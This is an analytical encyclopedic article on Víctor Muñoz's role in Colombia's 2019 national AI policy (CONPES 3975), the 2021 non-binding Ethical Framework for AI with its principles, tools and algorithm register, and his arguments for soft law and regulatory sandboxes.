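# Víctor Muñoz and Colombia's National AI Policy and Ethics Framework

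## Víctor Muñoz and the 2019 national AI policy

Víctor Muñoz is a Colombian industrial engineer and technology executive who advised President Iván Duque on digital transformation from 2018 and ran the president's office from February 2021 to August 2022. In those years Colombia adopted a national AI policy and later a non-binding ethical framework for AI. The policy, CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), is usually known by its number, CONPES 3975. Several institutions produced it, and Muñoz's role is less clear than his later biographies suggest.

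### From outsourcing to the presidency

Muñoz came to government from business. According to Inter-American Dialogue's *Victor Munoz*, a profile from his time as adviser, he was a vice-president at Carvajal Tecnología y Servicios and then headed the multinational Comdata in Latin America. He also co-founded the polling firm Guarumo and several start-ups, and Aspen Digital's *Víctor Muñoz* reports that he has invested in more than 25 start-ups.

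Muñoz took up his first government post in 2018, but its title varies. The Inter-American Dialogue uses two versions on a single page, "Advisor on Innovation and Digital Transformation" and presidential adviser for economic affairs and digital transformation. The longer one matches the official name of his office, the Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital, which appears in CONPES 3975 and, slightly shortened, in Guío Español's *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2021). His profiles also call him Colombia's first government chief information officer.

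In February 2021 Duque made Muñoz director of DAPRE, the Administrative Department of the Presidency, a post of ministerial rank. He held it until Duque's term ended on 7 August 2022. His website gives the title as "General Secretary of the Republic", a rough foreign equivalent of the Colombian title. The job covered the COVID-19 vaccination plan, economic recovery and the peace agreement, so AI can only have been a small part of it. He is now a partner in the consultancy Argia, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and a visiting fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

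### What a CONPES document is, and who wrote this one

CONPES is the National Council for Economic and Social Policy, whose members are the president, the vice-president and the ministers. The name also refers to the numbered documents that the council approves, which the National Planning Department (DNP) drafts with the relevant ministries.

A CONPES document is a work plan for the executive branch, not a statute. It contains a diagnosis, a list of actions with a responsible body and dates for each, and a cost estimate. CONPES 3975, which the council approved on 8 November 2019, closes with eight recommendations, which approve the policy, ask agencies to set money aside for it, and make requests of DNP, the presidency, three ministries and the state procurement agency. The verb is nearly always *solicitar*, to request. None of the eight creates a duty for a private company, and even the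 ministries' commitments are conditional, since CONPES made the targets subject to available funds. The pressure to comply is mostly political, because the ministers who have to carry out the plan belong to the council that adopted it.

The cover lists DNP, the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) and DAPRE as preparers, but only DNP and MinTIC put the recommendations to the council. Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides (2024), in *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance*, report that the Inter-American Development Bank and CAF, the development bank of Latin America, provided technical assistance, and that Armando Guío, a consultant and Berkman Klein researcher, directed CAF's part. Their account of the process rests on a single interview, with Guío himself, so it may well give more room to the consultants' side than to the civil servants'.

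Aspen Digital, however, credits Muñoz with "leading the national public policy on Artificial Intelligence", and the Berkman Klein Center says that he led national initiatives in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The Inter-American Dialogue's older wording, that he "has driven the development and implementation" of policies for digital transformation, fits the document better. His office belonged to the presidency, CONPES listed it among the bodies whose participation the policy would need, and the presidency has a role in 11 of the 20 actions on AI. But the list of officials at the front of the document does not include him, and he did not become director of DAPRE until fifteen months later. Only his biographies credit him with sole or overall leadership, but it is reasonable to say that he led the presidency's share of the work.

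### The diagnosis

CONPES began its case with rankings. In the World Digital Competitiveness Ranking, which the Swiss business school IMD compiles, Colombia fell from 49th in 2014 to 58th in 2019, out of 63 countries. In the United Nations' e-government index, it fell from 31st in 2010 to 61st in 2018. A country can fall in rank because others improved faster, and CONPES interpreted Colombia's decline more or less that way. In its view, the country had made progress for two decades, but slowly and mainly in putting government services online.

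In a 2017 MinTIC survey of 3,011 companies, 66% had no person or unit in charge of information technology, and the most common reason, given by about 70%, was that the business did not need one. About 88% did not use AI. When the national business association ANDI asked companies what hindered digital transformation, 74% named a lack of culture, 62% a lack of knowledge, and 56% money. The council suspected that weak competition was behind this, since firms under little pressure from rivals have little reason to change.

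The 2019 policy traced Colombia's lag to four causes: barriers to adopting digital technology, too little innovation based on it, a shortage of people with the right skills, and a lack of preparation for the economic and social effects of AI.

The last of these included the OECD AI Principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019. The five principles are that AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and secure, and have people who answer for its results. The OECD also advised governments on research, digital infrastructure, agile policy and skills. Colombia had committed to the principles, but CONPES acknowledged that the country had not implemented them and had no regulation or measurement under way. This is a mild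 criticism, because the principles were less than six months old. The lack of implementation explains why so much of the later plan turns general commitments into guides, standards and reports.

The council also expected trouble in the labour market. Citing the Inter-American Development Bank, it said that 71% of the expected change in employment by 2030 would be in routine tasks that machines could take over, and that work that is hard to automate pays about 20% more per hour than other work. The gains from AI would therefore depend on whether displaced workers found new jobs. An automation-readiness index by The Economist and the engineering company ABB placed Colombia 19th of 25 countries.

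### Where the growth figure comes from

In its diagnosis, CONPES forecast that AI could bring annual growth of at least 4.5% of GDP over the next ten years. From this it concluded that no other emerging technology had evidence of comparable growth. This is a large part of why its policy on digital technology in general singled out AI.

The credit reads "CIPPEC, 2018". According to The Standard CIO's *AI+ Tour* (2018), Microsoft commissioned a study from CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, to accompany a promotional tour of eight countries, including Colombia. The volume on Argentina, *Inteligencia artificial y crecimiento económico* (Albrieu, Rapetti and colleagues, 2018), has a chapter of growth scenarios. But the bibliography of CONPES 3975 has no entry for CIPPEC, so a reader cannot check what the 4.5% measures. It may be the growth rate of the whole economy in a scenario where AI spreads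 quickly, or it may be only the extra growth from AI, as the wording of the sentence suggests.

A similar figure appears with a different meaning in *The Colombian case*, a 2021 paper by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio. The paper cites an unnamed Argentine think tank for the claim that AI could contribute "an increase of 4,4% of economic growth in the next decade". It does not specify the country, and the cited work is missing from its reference list too.

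The two versions differ greatly. An economy that grows by 4.5% a year is about 55% larger after ten years. If AI adds 4.4% over the whole decade, the yearly effect is a little over 0.4%. Muñoz and colleagues also cite an estimate from the consultancy Accenture that AI could add one percentage point to growth in Latin America. An extra 4.5 points every year would be more than four times that. Most likely, 4.5% was a total growth rate in an optimistic scenario and was no longer labelled as such by the time it reached the policy, but this is a guess without the original. Either way, the number came from a study that a seller of AI had paid for, and it is too loosely sourced to support the argument the council based on it.

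### The fourteen principles

Before the diagnosis, CONPES set out 14 principles for developing AI in Colombia, which it said could change as the technology evolved. The stated aim was to balance protecting Colombians against the danger of excessive regulation.

Four of the 14 principles have the word "market" in their headings. Colombia is to become a "laboratory" for its own AI market, with designers, suppliers, intermediaries and consumers (principle 1), and the government is to favour innovations that create new markets and thereby bring talent and regulatory change (principle 2). Under principle 6, this market should also reach poor and vulnerable people and narrow the gap between city and countryside. Principle 8 covers investors' need for legal certainty and the idea that a policy based on consensus is more likely to last.

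Principle 3 has the most consequences for regulators. Any regulation that affects the development of AI must come with evidence that the state needs to intervene, and regulators should weigh its costs against its benefits. For example, a supervisor might suspect that banks' scoring models turn down applicants from poor districts. Before issuing a rule on such models, it would have to document the problem, show that intervention is necessary and estimate what the rule would cost. The burden of proof is on the supervisor, so this principle does not require a bank to show that its model is fair.

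There is a decent argument for this order in a country where 88% of surveyed firms did not use AI, because rules written in 2019 would have rested largely on guesswork or on other countries' experience. But companies often hold the evidence, and a regulator that cannot demand it may never meet the burden of proof. Harms such as discrimination are also hard to include in a cost-benefit calculation. CONPES did not specify how much evidence is enough, or who decides. Under Principle 12, which applies the same approach to employment, the government should monitor the labour market and use its findings to design protections for workers.

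Principle 4, on experimentation, calls for new models of regulation that let supervisors learn about a technology while entrepreneurs try out new businesses. Muñoz later argued for regulatory sandboxes, which rest on the same idea. The principle also introduces risk-based governance in government and companies, which means scrutinizing a system according to the damage it could do. A program that recommends films gets little scrutiny, while one that helps diagnose cancer gets a lot. This softens principle 3 somewhat, because a serious enough risk can justify acting before anyone has been hurt. But the council set no risk levels and gave no examples of high-risk uses. A regulator could cite principle 4 to act on a plausible but undocumented harm, or principle 3 to wait.

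Principle 5, on data access, calls for large, structured databases that work with one another, and for fewer "unnecessary and unjustified" barriers to developers who want to use them. Data protection law should still guarantee citizens' rights, within a framework of risk management.

Principle 7, on ethics, covers challenges including justice, freedom, non-discrimination, transparency, security, privacy and human rights. The state is to work out its answers with the private sector and scientific and academic experts. Those partners do not include civil society organisations or the people AI systems affect, which is odd given the subject.

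To develop talent, Colombia should experiment with fast, intensive training for people of any age (principle 9), support university projects that feed the AI market (principle 10), attract foreign experts (principle 11) and maintain a steady exchange with leading institutions abroad (principle 14).

Under principle 13, the state should create the conditions for a competitive market and become one of its big customers by buying solutions to public problems from entrepreneurs.

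Thoene and colleagues describe these principles as based on the OECD's. That is true of the ethics principle and, on a generous reading, the one on inclusion. Most of the others have more in common with the OECD's advice to governments about investment, skills and policy than with its five principles, which describe what an AI system should be like. Colombia's 14 principles mostly describe what sort of market the country should have.

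Their overall label is a "market-oriented state model that promotes self-regulation", meaning that private firms drive innovation and the state mostly limits itself to soft guidance. This fits principles 1 to 4 well but principle 13 less well, since a government that plans to be a major buyer of a technology is doing more than offering guidance. The action plan also includes public research funding and training.

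### The action plan

The plan has four specific objectives, one for each cause in the diagnosis, divided into 14 lines of action. Lines 1 to 3 cover removing barriers to adoption, lines 4 to 7 digital innovation, lines 8 to 12 skills, and lines 13 and 14 AI together with other new technologies. The text contains 63 actions, though Thoene and colleagues count 62. Twenty of the actions are in line 13, the only line wholly about creating the conditions for AI.

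Many of those twenty produce a document. MinTIC and the presidency were to write an ethical framework between January and November 2020. MinTIC was also to draw up standards for inclusive AI, starting with which groups the technology might marginalise. DNP and the presidency were to prepare a cybersecurity policy by March 2020 that would cover attacks on AI systems themselves, such as adversarial machine learning, in which someone alters the input to make a model fail. DNP had until December 2020 to review existing regulation and identify rules that held back an AI market. This review extended principle 3 to laws already in force, and its brief did not include looking for gaps in protection.

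Under the policy, MinTIC and the competition and consumer authority were also to set guidelines for data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people or organisations it comes from. The labour ministry would study AI's effect on jobs. The education ministry would train teachers, and MinTIC would prepare courses for senior managers in government and business. The presidency would lead three actions: technical help for supervisors who wanted to set up sandboxes, a work plan for a technology policy centre affiliated with the World Economic Forum, and an international council of experts.

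Colciencias, then the state science agency, had three of the twenty. It was to open a permanent line of funding for AI research and development by June 2020, plan how scientific knowledge would reach companies, and create a mechanism for bringing in experts from abroad.

CONPES gave every action in the policy a responsible body, a start date and an end date, and scheduled regular progress reports. Thoene and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the policy "does not define actors, responsibilities, partnerships, or monitoring and evaluation mechanisms". A better criticism is that most of the actions in line 13 are complete once a plan, a guide or a study exists, so an agency could meet its deadline without any change in how AI systems work.

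### The budget

CONPES estimated that the digital transformation policy as a whole, including AI, would cost 121,619 million pesos, roughly US$36 million at the exchange rate of the time.

| Body | Total 2019–2022 (million pesos) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Education | 55,424 | 45.6% |
| MinTIC | 40,239 | 33.1% |
| Tax and customs authority | 15,272 | 12.6% |
| Ministry of Health | 3,155 | 2.6% |
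| DNP | 2,386 | 2.0% |
| National training service (SENA) | 2,070 | 1.7% |
| DAPRE | 1,884 | 1.5% |
| Four smaller bodies together | 1,189 | 1.0% |
| Colciencias | none listed | – |
| Ministry of Commerce | none listed | – |

Education and MinTIC together account for almost four-fifths of the money. Much of the remainder has little to do with AI. The tax authority's actions were an electronic invoicing platform and its own digital overhaul, and the health ministry's was a system for sharing medical records. The table divides the money by agency, not by action, so it does not show how much was meant for AI. Calling the 121,619 million Colombia's AI budget overstates that budget, probably by a wide margin.

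About a fifth of the total, 24,398 million pesos, was budgeted for 2019, although the council approved the policy with less than eight weeks of that year left. Ministries can hardly have started and paid for new programmes on that scale by December, so part of the budget was presumably existing spending that the policy put under a new heading. Nearly half of the total was budgeted for 2020. The summary describes a five-year period, but the funding ends in 2022, the year Duque left office.

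DAPRE's 1,884 million pesos comes to a little over half a million dollars across three years. With that money, the presidency had to coordinate or support more than half of the AI actions, along with sandboxes in finance, health, farming and government technology. It was enough for advisers, consultants and meetings, which suggests that the presidency's role was to steer other bodies' work rather than pay for it.

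The most awkward entry is the row for Colciencias, which has a dash in every year even though the agency had four actions in the policy, including the permanent AI research fund. A dash does not necessarily mean that no money existed, since agencies could use their ordinary budgets, and the commerce ministry has the same dashes beside its seven actions. Existing staff can write a plan or publish a list of people with doctorates, but a research fund consists of money, and the council ordered one without specifying an amount. In its next AI policy, CONPES (2025) still found that Colombia had low capacity for AI research and development.

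## The Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence

The Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia is a non-binding guide that sets out principles for AI systems and provides tools for applying them. The government wanted a single framework for the public and private sectors, and the 2019 policy set a deadline of November 2020 for it. A complete draft was ready by August 2020.

Guío Español, the consultant who had directed CAF's technical assistance for the 2019 policy, wrote the draft. CAF commissioned it for Muñoz's office in the presidency. María Isabel Mejía supervised the work, and she, Muñoz and Carlos Santiso reviewed it. According to a note at the front, the text did not represent the official views of the government or of CAF. Muñoz's documented role at this stage was as client and reviewer.

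Muñoz and colleagues give the government more credit, writing that it "created a first draft" and then held discussion tables where international organisations, NGOs, companies, students and university managers commented on the text. Companies had a separate technical table, which helped regulators see where particular tools might hinder innovation. At another table, universities asked for ethics in AI courses. The paper reports that the conclusions of every table went into the final framework, but does not link any specific change to a particular table.

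The paper by Muñoz, Elena Tamayo and Guío is close to an insider's account. The university repository that holds it lists Muñoz and Tamayo as working in the presidency, and Tamayo and Guío also co-wrote the framework. The paper is good evidence of what the government intended, but weaker evidence of how well the consultation went.

### From the draft to the 2021 version

Guío, Tamayo, Pablo Gómez Ayerbe and María Paula Mujica wrote the final version, which DAPRE published. It is usually dated 2021, but the law article *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio para la inteligencia* (Ulrich Astaiza, 2023) dates it to 2020. A library record also gives 2020 for an English translation, *Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital, 2020). The text may have circulated late in 2020 before DAPRE issued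 it, or the translation may be of an earlier version.

The Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence has nine principles, down from ten in the draft, because it merges transparency with explanation. In the draft, transparency means giving out information about a system, while explanation means that the people it affects can understand that information. A ministry that puts 400 pages of technical documents online has been transparent but probably has not explained the system. A merged principle can still require both, but it makes it easier for a ministry to do only one and claim to have met the whole principle.

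The toolbox shrank more, from fifteen tools to eight. Of the eight that Muñoz and colleagues name, only the algorithm register was new. Their list omits algorithm auditing, which was in the draft. If the final text dropped it, that is a loss, because an audit was the tool most likely to bring in somebody from outside the agency to test a system.

The final text also no longer addressed companies directly. Ulrich Astaiza quotes a passage that calls it a "guía no obligatoria" (non-mandatory guide) for AI in the national public sector. Muñoz and colleagues still expected public bodies' use of such a guide to give it credibility with companies later. The companies' table may have influenced these changes, since it discussed tools that hinder innovation, but this is speculation.

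The presidency (Presidencia de la República) also issued *Directiva Presidencial 03 de 2021* in March 2021, which gave national executive bodies guidelines on cloud services, AI, digital security and data management. Under the next government, it produced *Uso responsable de la IA*, a new ethics guide for public bodies.

### The principles

Guío Español drew the principles in the August 2020 draft from a map of existing ones that the Berkman Klein Center had published in January 2020. He chose those he thought Colombia needed.

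| Principle | What it asks of those who build or use AI |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Give full information on a system's design, operation and impact, short of business secrets |
| Explanation | Make that information understandable to developers, users and the people affected |
| Privacy | Respect people's private lives, and do not use their information or profile them without authorisation |
| Human control | Leave decisions to people, and allow more autonomy only as the technology matures |
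| Security | Do not harm people's physical or mental health and integrity |
| Responsibility | Answer for a system's results and for any damage |
| Non-discrimination | Avoid results that harm a particular group or limit the rights of marginalised people |
| Inclusion | Involve historically marginalised groups from design to evaluation |
| Children's rights | Put the best interests of children and adolescents first |
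| Social benefit | Serve a clear and identifiable benefit to society |

Some of the framework's principles exclude much more than others. The social benefit principle excludes very little, since lower costs and higher productivity both count as benefits. The principle on children is much stricter, because it bars any use of minors' data outside activities that serve their best interests.

The framework states each principle in general terms, then interprets it in three ways, following a scheme from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. The ethics of data covers how people collect and use information, the ethics of algorithms covers how a model reaches its results, and the ethics of practices covers how the people and organisations around the system behave.

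The framework applies privacy, for example, at the levels of data, algorithms and practices. For data, an agency generally needs authorisation to use personal information and has to let people correct mistakes in it. For algorithms, the model should use only the personal information it needs and should not base decisions on people's private characteristics. For practices, staff should assess privacy risks and have procedures for answering the people affected. Checking each level is useful because a system can pass at one and fail at another. An agency may have consent for every record it holds and still build a model that profiles people in ways they never agreed to.

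In the draft's chapter on risks, Guío Español drew on the AI Now Institute, a research group, to call for suspending facial recognition in sensitive public and social settings. This was one of the draft's strongest demands, but neither the ten principles nor the fifteen tools include it.

### Human control

For systems with some autonomy, Guío Español proposed two phases. In the first, usually called human-in-the-loop, people have full control of decisions, especially once a system is in use. An algorithm may recommend an action but not act by itself. The second phase, which he called "human-over-the-loop", begins when the technology has matured in Colombia. Systems may then make more decisions themselves, but people can still intervene, above all when results are bad. He wanted the transition to take account of social effects, particularly on jobs.

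For example, a benefits office might start with software that sorts applications while an official approves or rejects each one. Years later, the software could approve simple cases, and the official would handle appeals and watch for errors.

It is hard to know when the second phase has begun, because the draft sets no test of maturity and names nobody to apply one. It also ties the change to how mature the technology is in the country rather than to each system's record, although a program that books appointments could safely run by itself long before one that decides on pensions. Full control can also be a formality, since an official who has two minutes for each recommendation will probably accept nearly all of them.

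Under the security principle, only people may make decisions that put someone's life or physical integrity at risk, and this limit applies in both phases. In fields such as health and national security, an algorithm can only guide those decisions. A person must also be able to step into a chatbot conversation at any time.

The draft covers only AI that does specific tasks, mainly machine learning. Guío Español excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities, because he considered it far from the technology of 2020. He thought debating AGI or machine consciousness would be exhausting and would distract from more urgent matters, such as data processing and the design of algorithms that already affected thousands of people.

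The technical half of this argument is out of date in 2026. General-purpose models now handle many kinds of work and can act as agents on long tasks. Whether or not these models count as AGI, an agency can no longer assume that its system does only one thing, and officials have a harder time checking every step. The other half holds up better, because a biased scoring model does the same damage no matter how close AGI is.

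### Who answers for the damage

Under the responsibility principle, designers, developers and those who put a system into use share liability for any damage, unless there is sufficient proof that only one of them was at fault. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty score therefore does not have to find out first whether the fault lay in the model, the software or the office that used it. Guío Español also wanted to restrict contracts in which one party limits its responsibility.

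The detailed readings do not fit this rule very well. Under the ethics of data, responsibility must never fall on just one of the organisations that collect and process the data, which removes the exception. Under the ethics of algorithms, designers are responsible for their algorithm only until somebody puts it into use. After that, the user is responsible for its results. Most damage happens when a system is in use, so a software supplier could argue that the agency alone is liable, which is close to the opposite of the general rule.

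The framework is a voluntary guide. Ulrich Astaiza calls it interesting and advanced but objects that nobody can enforce it. He compares it with the disciplinary code for Colombian lawyers, under which a breach of professional ethics can lead to anything from a reprimand to the loss of the right to practise, and he wants Congress to write an ethics code for AI with its own sanctions. Shared liability is the principle that most needs such a law, because a person seeking compensation needs a rule that a court will apply.

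### The tools

Guío Español thought the framework would achieve little without tools, though he conceded that no tool guaranteed success. Agencies could choose the tools that suited them. Most come from other countries, and their quality varies a good deal.

Algorithm assessment follows a 2018 review in New Zealand, which mapped the algorithms that government agencies used and found that most agencies had no formal process for reviewing them. Auditing goes further by testing how a system behaves, for example with a controlled experiment to see whether it treats women and men differently. The draft notes that academics and journalists had done most such audits, often in breach of companies' terms of service, and that they needed to be done more systematically and legally.

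Data cleaning is the weakest of the tools. Its six steps, which come from a blog post by Geotab, a company that sells vehicle-tracking systems, cover tasks such as tracking mistakes, standardising entries and removing duplicates. The stated aim is to limit both prejudice and error, but a police database can be free of duplicates and typing errors and still reflect years of heavier policing in poor districts.

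The fourth tool, "intelligent explanation", means explaining a system only where the benefits exceed the costs. A toaster, for example, does not need to explain its timing. For a system that approves loans, it may be worth accepting a less accurate model if it can be checked for discrimination. This is sensible, but it weakens the principle of explanation, which has no such condition. The draft also does not specify who weighs the costs and benefits, and an agency that estimates its own costs will tend to give a high figure.

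Before an agency puts a system into use, it carries out a legitimacy assessment developed by the World Wide Web Foundation. The agency checks that it can explain the procedure, that it knows who is responsible for each part, and that the results are fair. Risk management, based on a model from Singapore, ranks possible harms by likelihood and severity. Codes of conduct set out what an organisation expects of its staff, including how they should prevent bias. A privacy impact assessment identifies and reduces risks before anyone processes personal data.

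Despite the freedom to choose, Guío Español wanted two accuracy measures to be compulsory before any system went into use, which is odd in a voluntary guide. One is the confusion matrix, a table that counts a system's correct and incorrect answers of each kind. The other is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the system finds):

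F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system flags 100 benefit claims as fraudulent. It is right about 60 of them and misses 20 other fraudulent claims. Precision is 0.6, recall is 60 out of 80, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67. But F1 would be the same if all 40 wrongly accused people came from one ethnic group. The agency has to break down its errors by group to notice that, as it should under the non-discrimination principle.

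### An example: adoption interviews

Muñoz and colleagues cite an AI system at the Colombian Institute of Family Welfare, the national body in charge of adoption, as an example of AI for social benefit. Psychosocial teams interview prospective adoptive parents to evaluate their suitability, and the institute uses the system in that process. Muñoz and colleagues do not explain what the system takes in, what it produces or how much weight the teams give its output.

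If, hypothetically, the system analysed interview answers and gave each applicant a suitability score, human control would require a psychologist to make the decision and treat the score as advice. The children's principle would put the child's interests ahead of the institute's wish to save time. Explanation would easily pass the cost-benefit test, because a rejected couple has a lot at stake.

Non-discrimination would mean checking whether the system wrongly gives low scores to, say, single people or same-sex couples more often than to others. If its developers had trained it on past decisions, it could have learned the interviewers' prejudices along with their good judgement.

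The privacy principle is harder to apply. The draft asks that algorithms not base decisions on characteristics from a person's private sphere, but an adoption interview is largely about private life, including relationships, health, money and childhood. Read literally, the principle would rule out scoring applicants by algorithm. A looser reading that accepted the applicants' consent would allow almost any question, and consent means less than usual here because people who hope to adopt can hardly refuse. The framework needed a way to choose between principles when they conflict, but the draft does not rank them, except to give priority to children's rights.

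Muñoz and colleagues saw "an opportunity to deepen" the use and evaluation of the principles in projects like this one. This suggests that in 2021 the institute's system illustrated the framework's aims more than the use of its tools.

### The algorithm register

The Ethical Algorithm Register is a public platform on which state bodies describe their AI systems. It was modelled on the city registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, but was meant to cover all of Colombia. Each entry includes a short description of the project, how it uses AI, the ethical risks, the steps to reduce them, the safeguards against discrimination, and contact details. Citizens can also use the platform to submit questions, concerns or examples of good practice.

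Muñoz and colleagues argue that the register can influence agencies through publicity, without penalties or new regulation. Once all public projects are visible, they reason, agencies will care about their ethical reputation and enter into "positive 'competition'" with one another. Citizens can also contact the people in charge, who then have to justify what they are doing.

This argument has some merit, because officials dislike looking worse than other ministries. But competition works only if every agency takes part and their systems can be compared, and here agencies describe their own systems. An agency with an embarrassing system is better off leaving it out, and without sanctions it loses little by doing so. The paper is also inconsistent about whether registration is mandatory. In one place, all public entities that use AI "must report" their algorithms, but in another, the framework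 only encourages them to use the register.

It is unclear how many systems the agencies entered and whether the platform is still online. Muñoz and colleagues describe the entries without counting them, so they offer a prediction about competition rather than evidence of it.

Other figures suggest how much a complete register would have had to cover. *Sistemas automatizados de toma de decisiones en el sector público colombiano* (Gutiérrez, 2023) used more than 300 sources to identify 113 automated decision systems in 51 public bodies. It concluded that there were more systems than those known, notably in security and policing. In a government survey for 2021, 233 of 2,939 public bodies reported using AI or software that automates routine office work. About 74% of these, or roughly 170, used AI. That is more than three times the number of bodies in Gutiérrez's database, although the definitions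 differ.

Even for the systems he found, cost information was available for only about 30%, and most had no information available on results. In one important case, a 2023 law deliberately made confidential the algorithm that estimates people's incomes to determine who is eligible for social programmes. Reputational pressure can do little about that algorithm while it remains secret.

Such registers often leave out results. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, counted 83 public algorithm registers worldwide, 75 of them active. They typically describe a system's purpose, data sources and technical design, but not its costs, procurement, audits or effects. Colombia's template was better than most because it covered ethical risks and discrimination. But its listed fields did not include data sources, error rates or results, so readers could not have used the register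 to check whether an agency's safeguards worked.

According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), Colombia's Joint Directive 007 of 2025 now requires active disclosure of government algorithmic systems, something only 18% of countries do.

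## Muñoz's case for voluntary rules and regulatory experiments

The government deliberately made the Ethical Framework voluntary, and Muñoz defended that choice in two 2021 papers with Elena Tamayo and Armando Guío. The fuller argument is in the paper for the University of San Andrés in Argentina, whose Center for Technology and Society Studies financed the research. The journal *Global Policy* published a companion paper that May. Both papers give the views of all three authors, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were Muñoz's own. He was still in office and was assessing his own government's work.

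### The risks and the obstacles

The San Andrés paper begins with three risks for Latin America. One is discrimination, because firms in rich countries train most of the systems that the region uses, often on data that does not represent its ethnically diverse population. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for error rates of 34.7% for women of colour and 8% for white men. The study actually reported 0.8% for white men, which supports the point much more strongly.

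The paper's examples of threats to civil liberties come from Argentina and Brazil. The province of Salta used a Microsoft platform to identify women with early pregnancies, using names and addresses without their consent. In Rio de Janeiro, the authorities jailed a woman after a camera system misidentified her as a fugitive. The data security example, the exposure of 94 million Mexican voters' records in 2016, is weaker because a badly protected database is dangerous whether or not anybody uses AI.

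In *Global Policy*, Muñoz and colleagues list different problems: disinformation, unequal access to AI, and the export of China's social credit system. The two papers agree more on the remedy than on the problem. Muñoz and colleagues also write that Colombia had not yet prioritised risks because it was still studying other countries' experience. The government's 2019 policy, however, had called for risk-based governance.

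Many Latin American countries had signed up to international principles by then, but few had a clear way of applying them. The San Andrés paper gives five reasons:

1. There is no agreement on what an ethical AI system is.
2. Many systems are "black boxes", meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Uruguay's government, for example, relied on a private black box to allocate police resources.
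3. Policymakers think about ethics, while developers, who mostly work in rich countries, put innovation and growth first.
4. The people who design and use AI learn too little about ethics.
5. Principles usually come without practical tools or ways of holding anyone to account.

Most of these are problems of knowledge and coordination. The list omits a simpler reason, which is that an organisation can usually ignore a voluntary principle without consequences. The closest item on the list is the lack of accountability, but the remedies proposed for it, the framework's tools and the algorithm register, carry no penalties.

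Muñoz and colleagues are fairly candid about the limits of their approach. They cite a study, which they credit to the Association for Computing Machinery, that found no evidence that codes of ethics influence software developers' decisions. They warn of "ethics washing", in which organisations keep announcing principles while unethical uses continue. They also concede that some of the Ethical Framework's principles lack methods that would let anyone act on them. The finding about codes is the most damaging. The defence of the framework is that it has tools as well as principles, but Muñoz and colleagues offer no evidence that those tools change decisions either.

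### Why not ordinary regulation?

Muñoz and colleagues argue more directly against conventional law in the *Global Policy* paper. They argue that AI is hard to regulate because it acts with some autonomy, which makes it difficult to establish who caused a harm. Outsiders understand it poorly, its developers are scattered across countries, and it changes faster than rules do. In poorer countries, copying European data protection law would also burden small local firms, while unusual national rules might lead large foreign companies to leave a market they can do without.

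The point about autonomy is less convincing than the others. Courts often deal with harms whose cause is hard to prove. A legislature can help people who cannot show what went wrong by shifting the burden of proof to the company, while a voluntary guide does nothing for them.

Muñoz and his co-authors also reject pure self-regulation. They argue that companies know more about their systems than governments do, that they care about short-term revenue, and that most of them write their rules with their home countries in mind. Thoene and colleagues' description of the 2019 policy as a model that "promotes self-regulation" therefore does not quite fit Muñoz's position in 2021.

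What the authors want is something in between, which they call "smart regulation" in one paper and collaborative governance in the other. In collaborative governance, public and private parties jointly decide on both a goal and the means to reach it. "Private" here includes NGOs and civil society as well as companies. Muñoz and colleagues claim five advantages for it:

- Governments learn what companies know about the technology.
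- Decisions have more legitimacy than if the state acted alone.
- Rules can keep up with technical change.
- Companies avoid wasting research money on systems that regulators will later restrict.
- Companies that respect people's interests become more attractive to customers.

The first advantage is the strongest, because a regulator with few AI specialists needs companies' help. But those companies have an interest in what the regulator learns, and they may not volunteer the most worrying facts. Legitimacy depends on who takes part, and the authors note, when they discuss joint design of policy, that some citizens have more resources to participate than others. The saving on research depends on binding rules, or at least a believable threat of them, because a company that expects the guidance to stay voluntary has no future restriction to plan for.

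Soft law, meaning guidance without legal sanctions, is one way of putting this into practice. The paper lists three advantages: the procedure is simpler than for binding rules, the text can adapt to new technology, and organisations are less afraid to use AI because they do not face penalties. The last was a real benefit in Colombia, where most firms did not use AI. Critics object to it because it depends on organisations facing no consequences.

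Muñoz and his co-authors leave open the possibility of later legislation. They borrow a model from researchers Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida that puts technical standards and data governance in the near term, ethical principles in the medium term, and legislation in the long term. On this reading, the Ethical Framework was a stage on the way to law, but they do not say how long that stage should last or what evidence would justify ending it.

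### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under adapted rules and a regulator's supervision. The term comes from computing, where programmers run untrusted software in isolation so that it cannot damage anything else. Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, describes how financial regulators adopted the idea before it spread to AI.

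Suppose a lender wants to use an AI model to score people who have no credit history, and an existing rule requires a credit report for every loan. A sandbox might work like this:

1. The regulator announces which rules it can relax, who may apply and what they must show.
2. The lender applies, explaining what is new about the product, who would benefit and why the rule is an obstacle.
3. The two agree on terms, such as 500 customers, nine months, a maximum loan and the data that the lender must hand over.
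4. The lender makes real loans. The regulator watches the approvals, complaints and defaults, and can stop the test.
5. The lender leaves the sandbox and either seeks normal authorisation, changes the model or abandons it. The regulator decides whether the rule about credit reports still makes sense.

If the regulator never takes the last step of reconsidering the rule, the lender gets a temporary exemption and the public gains little. In the four European programmes that Camacho Gutiérrez examined, regulators mostly gave participants tailored advice and then produced guides or reports. She found no indicators for judging whether the programmes had succeeded.

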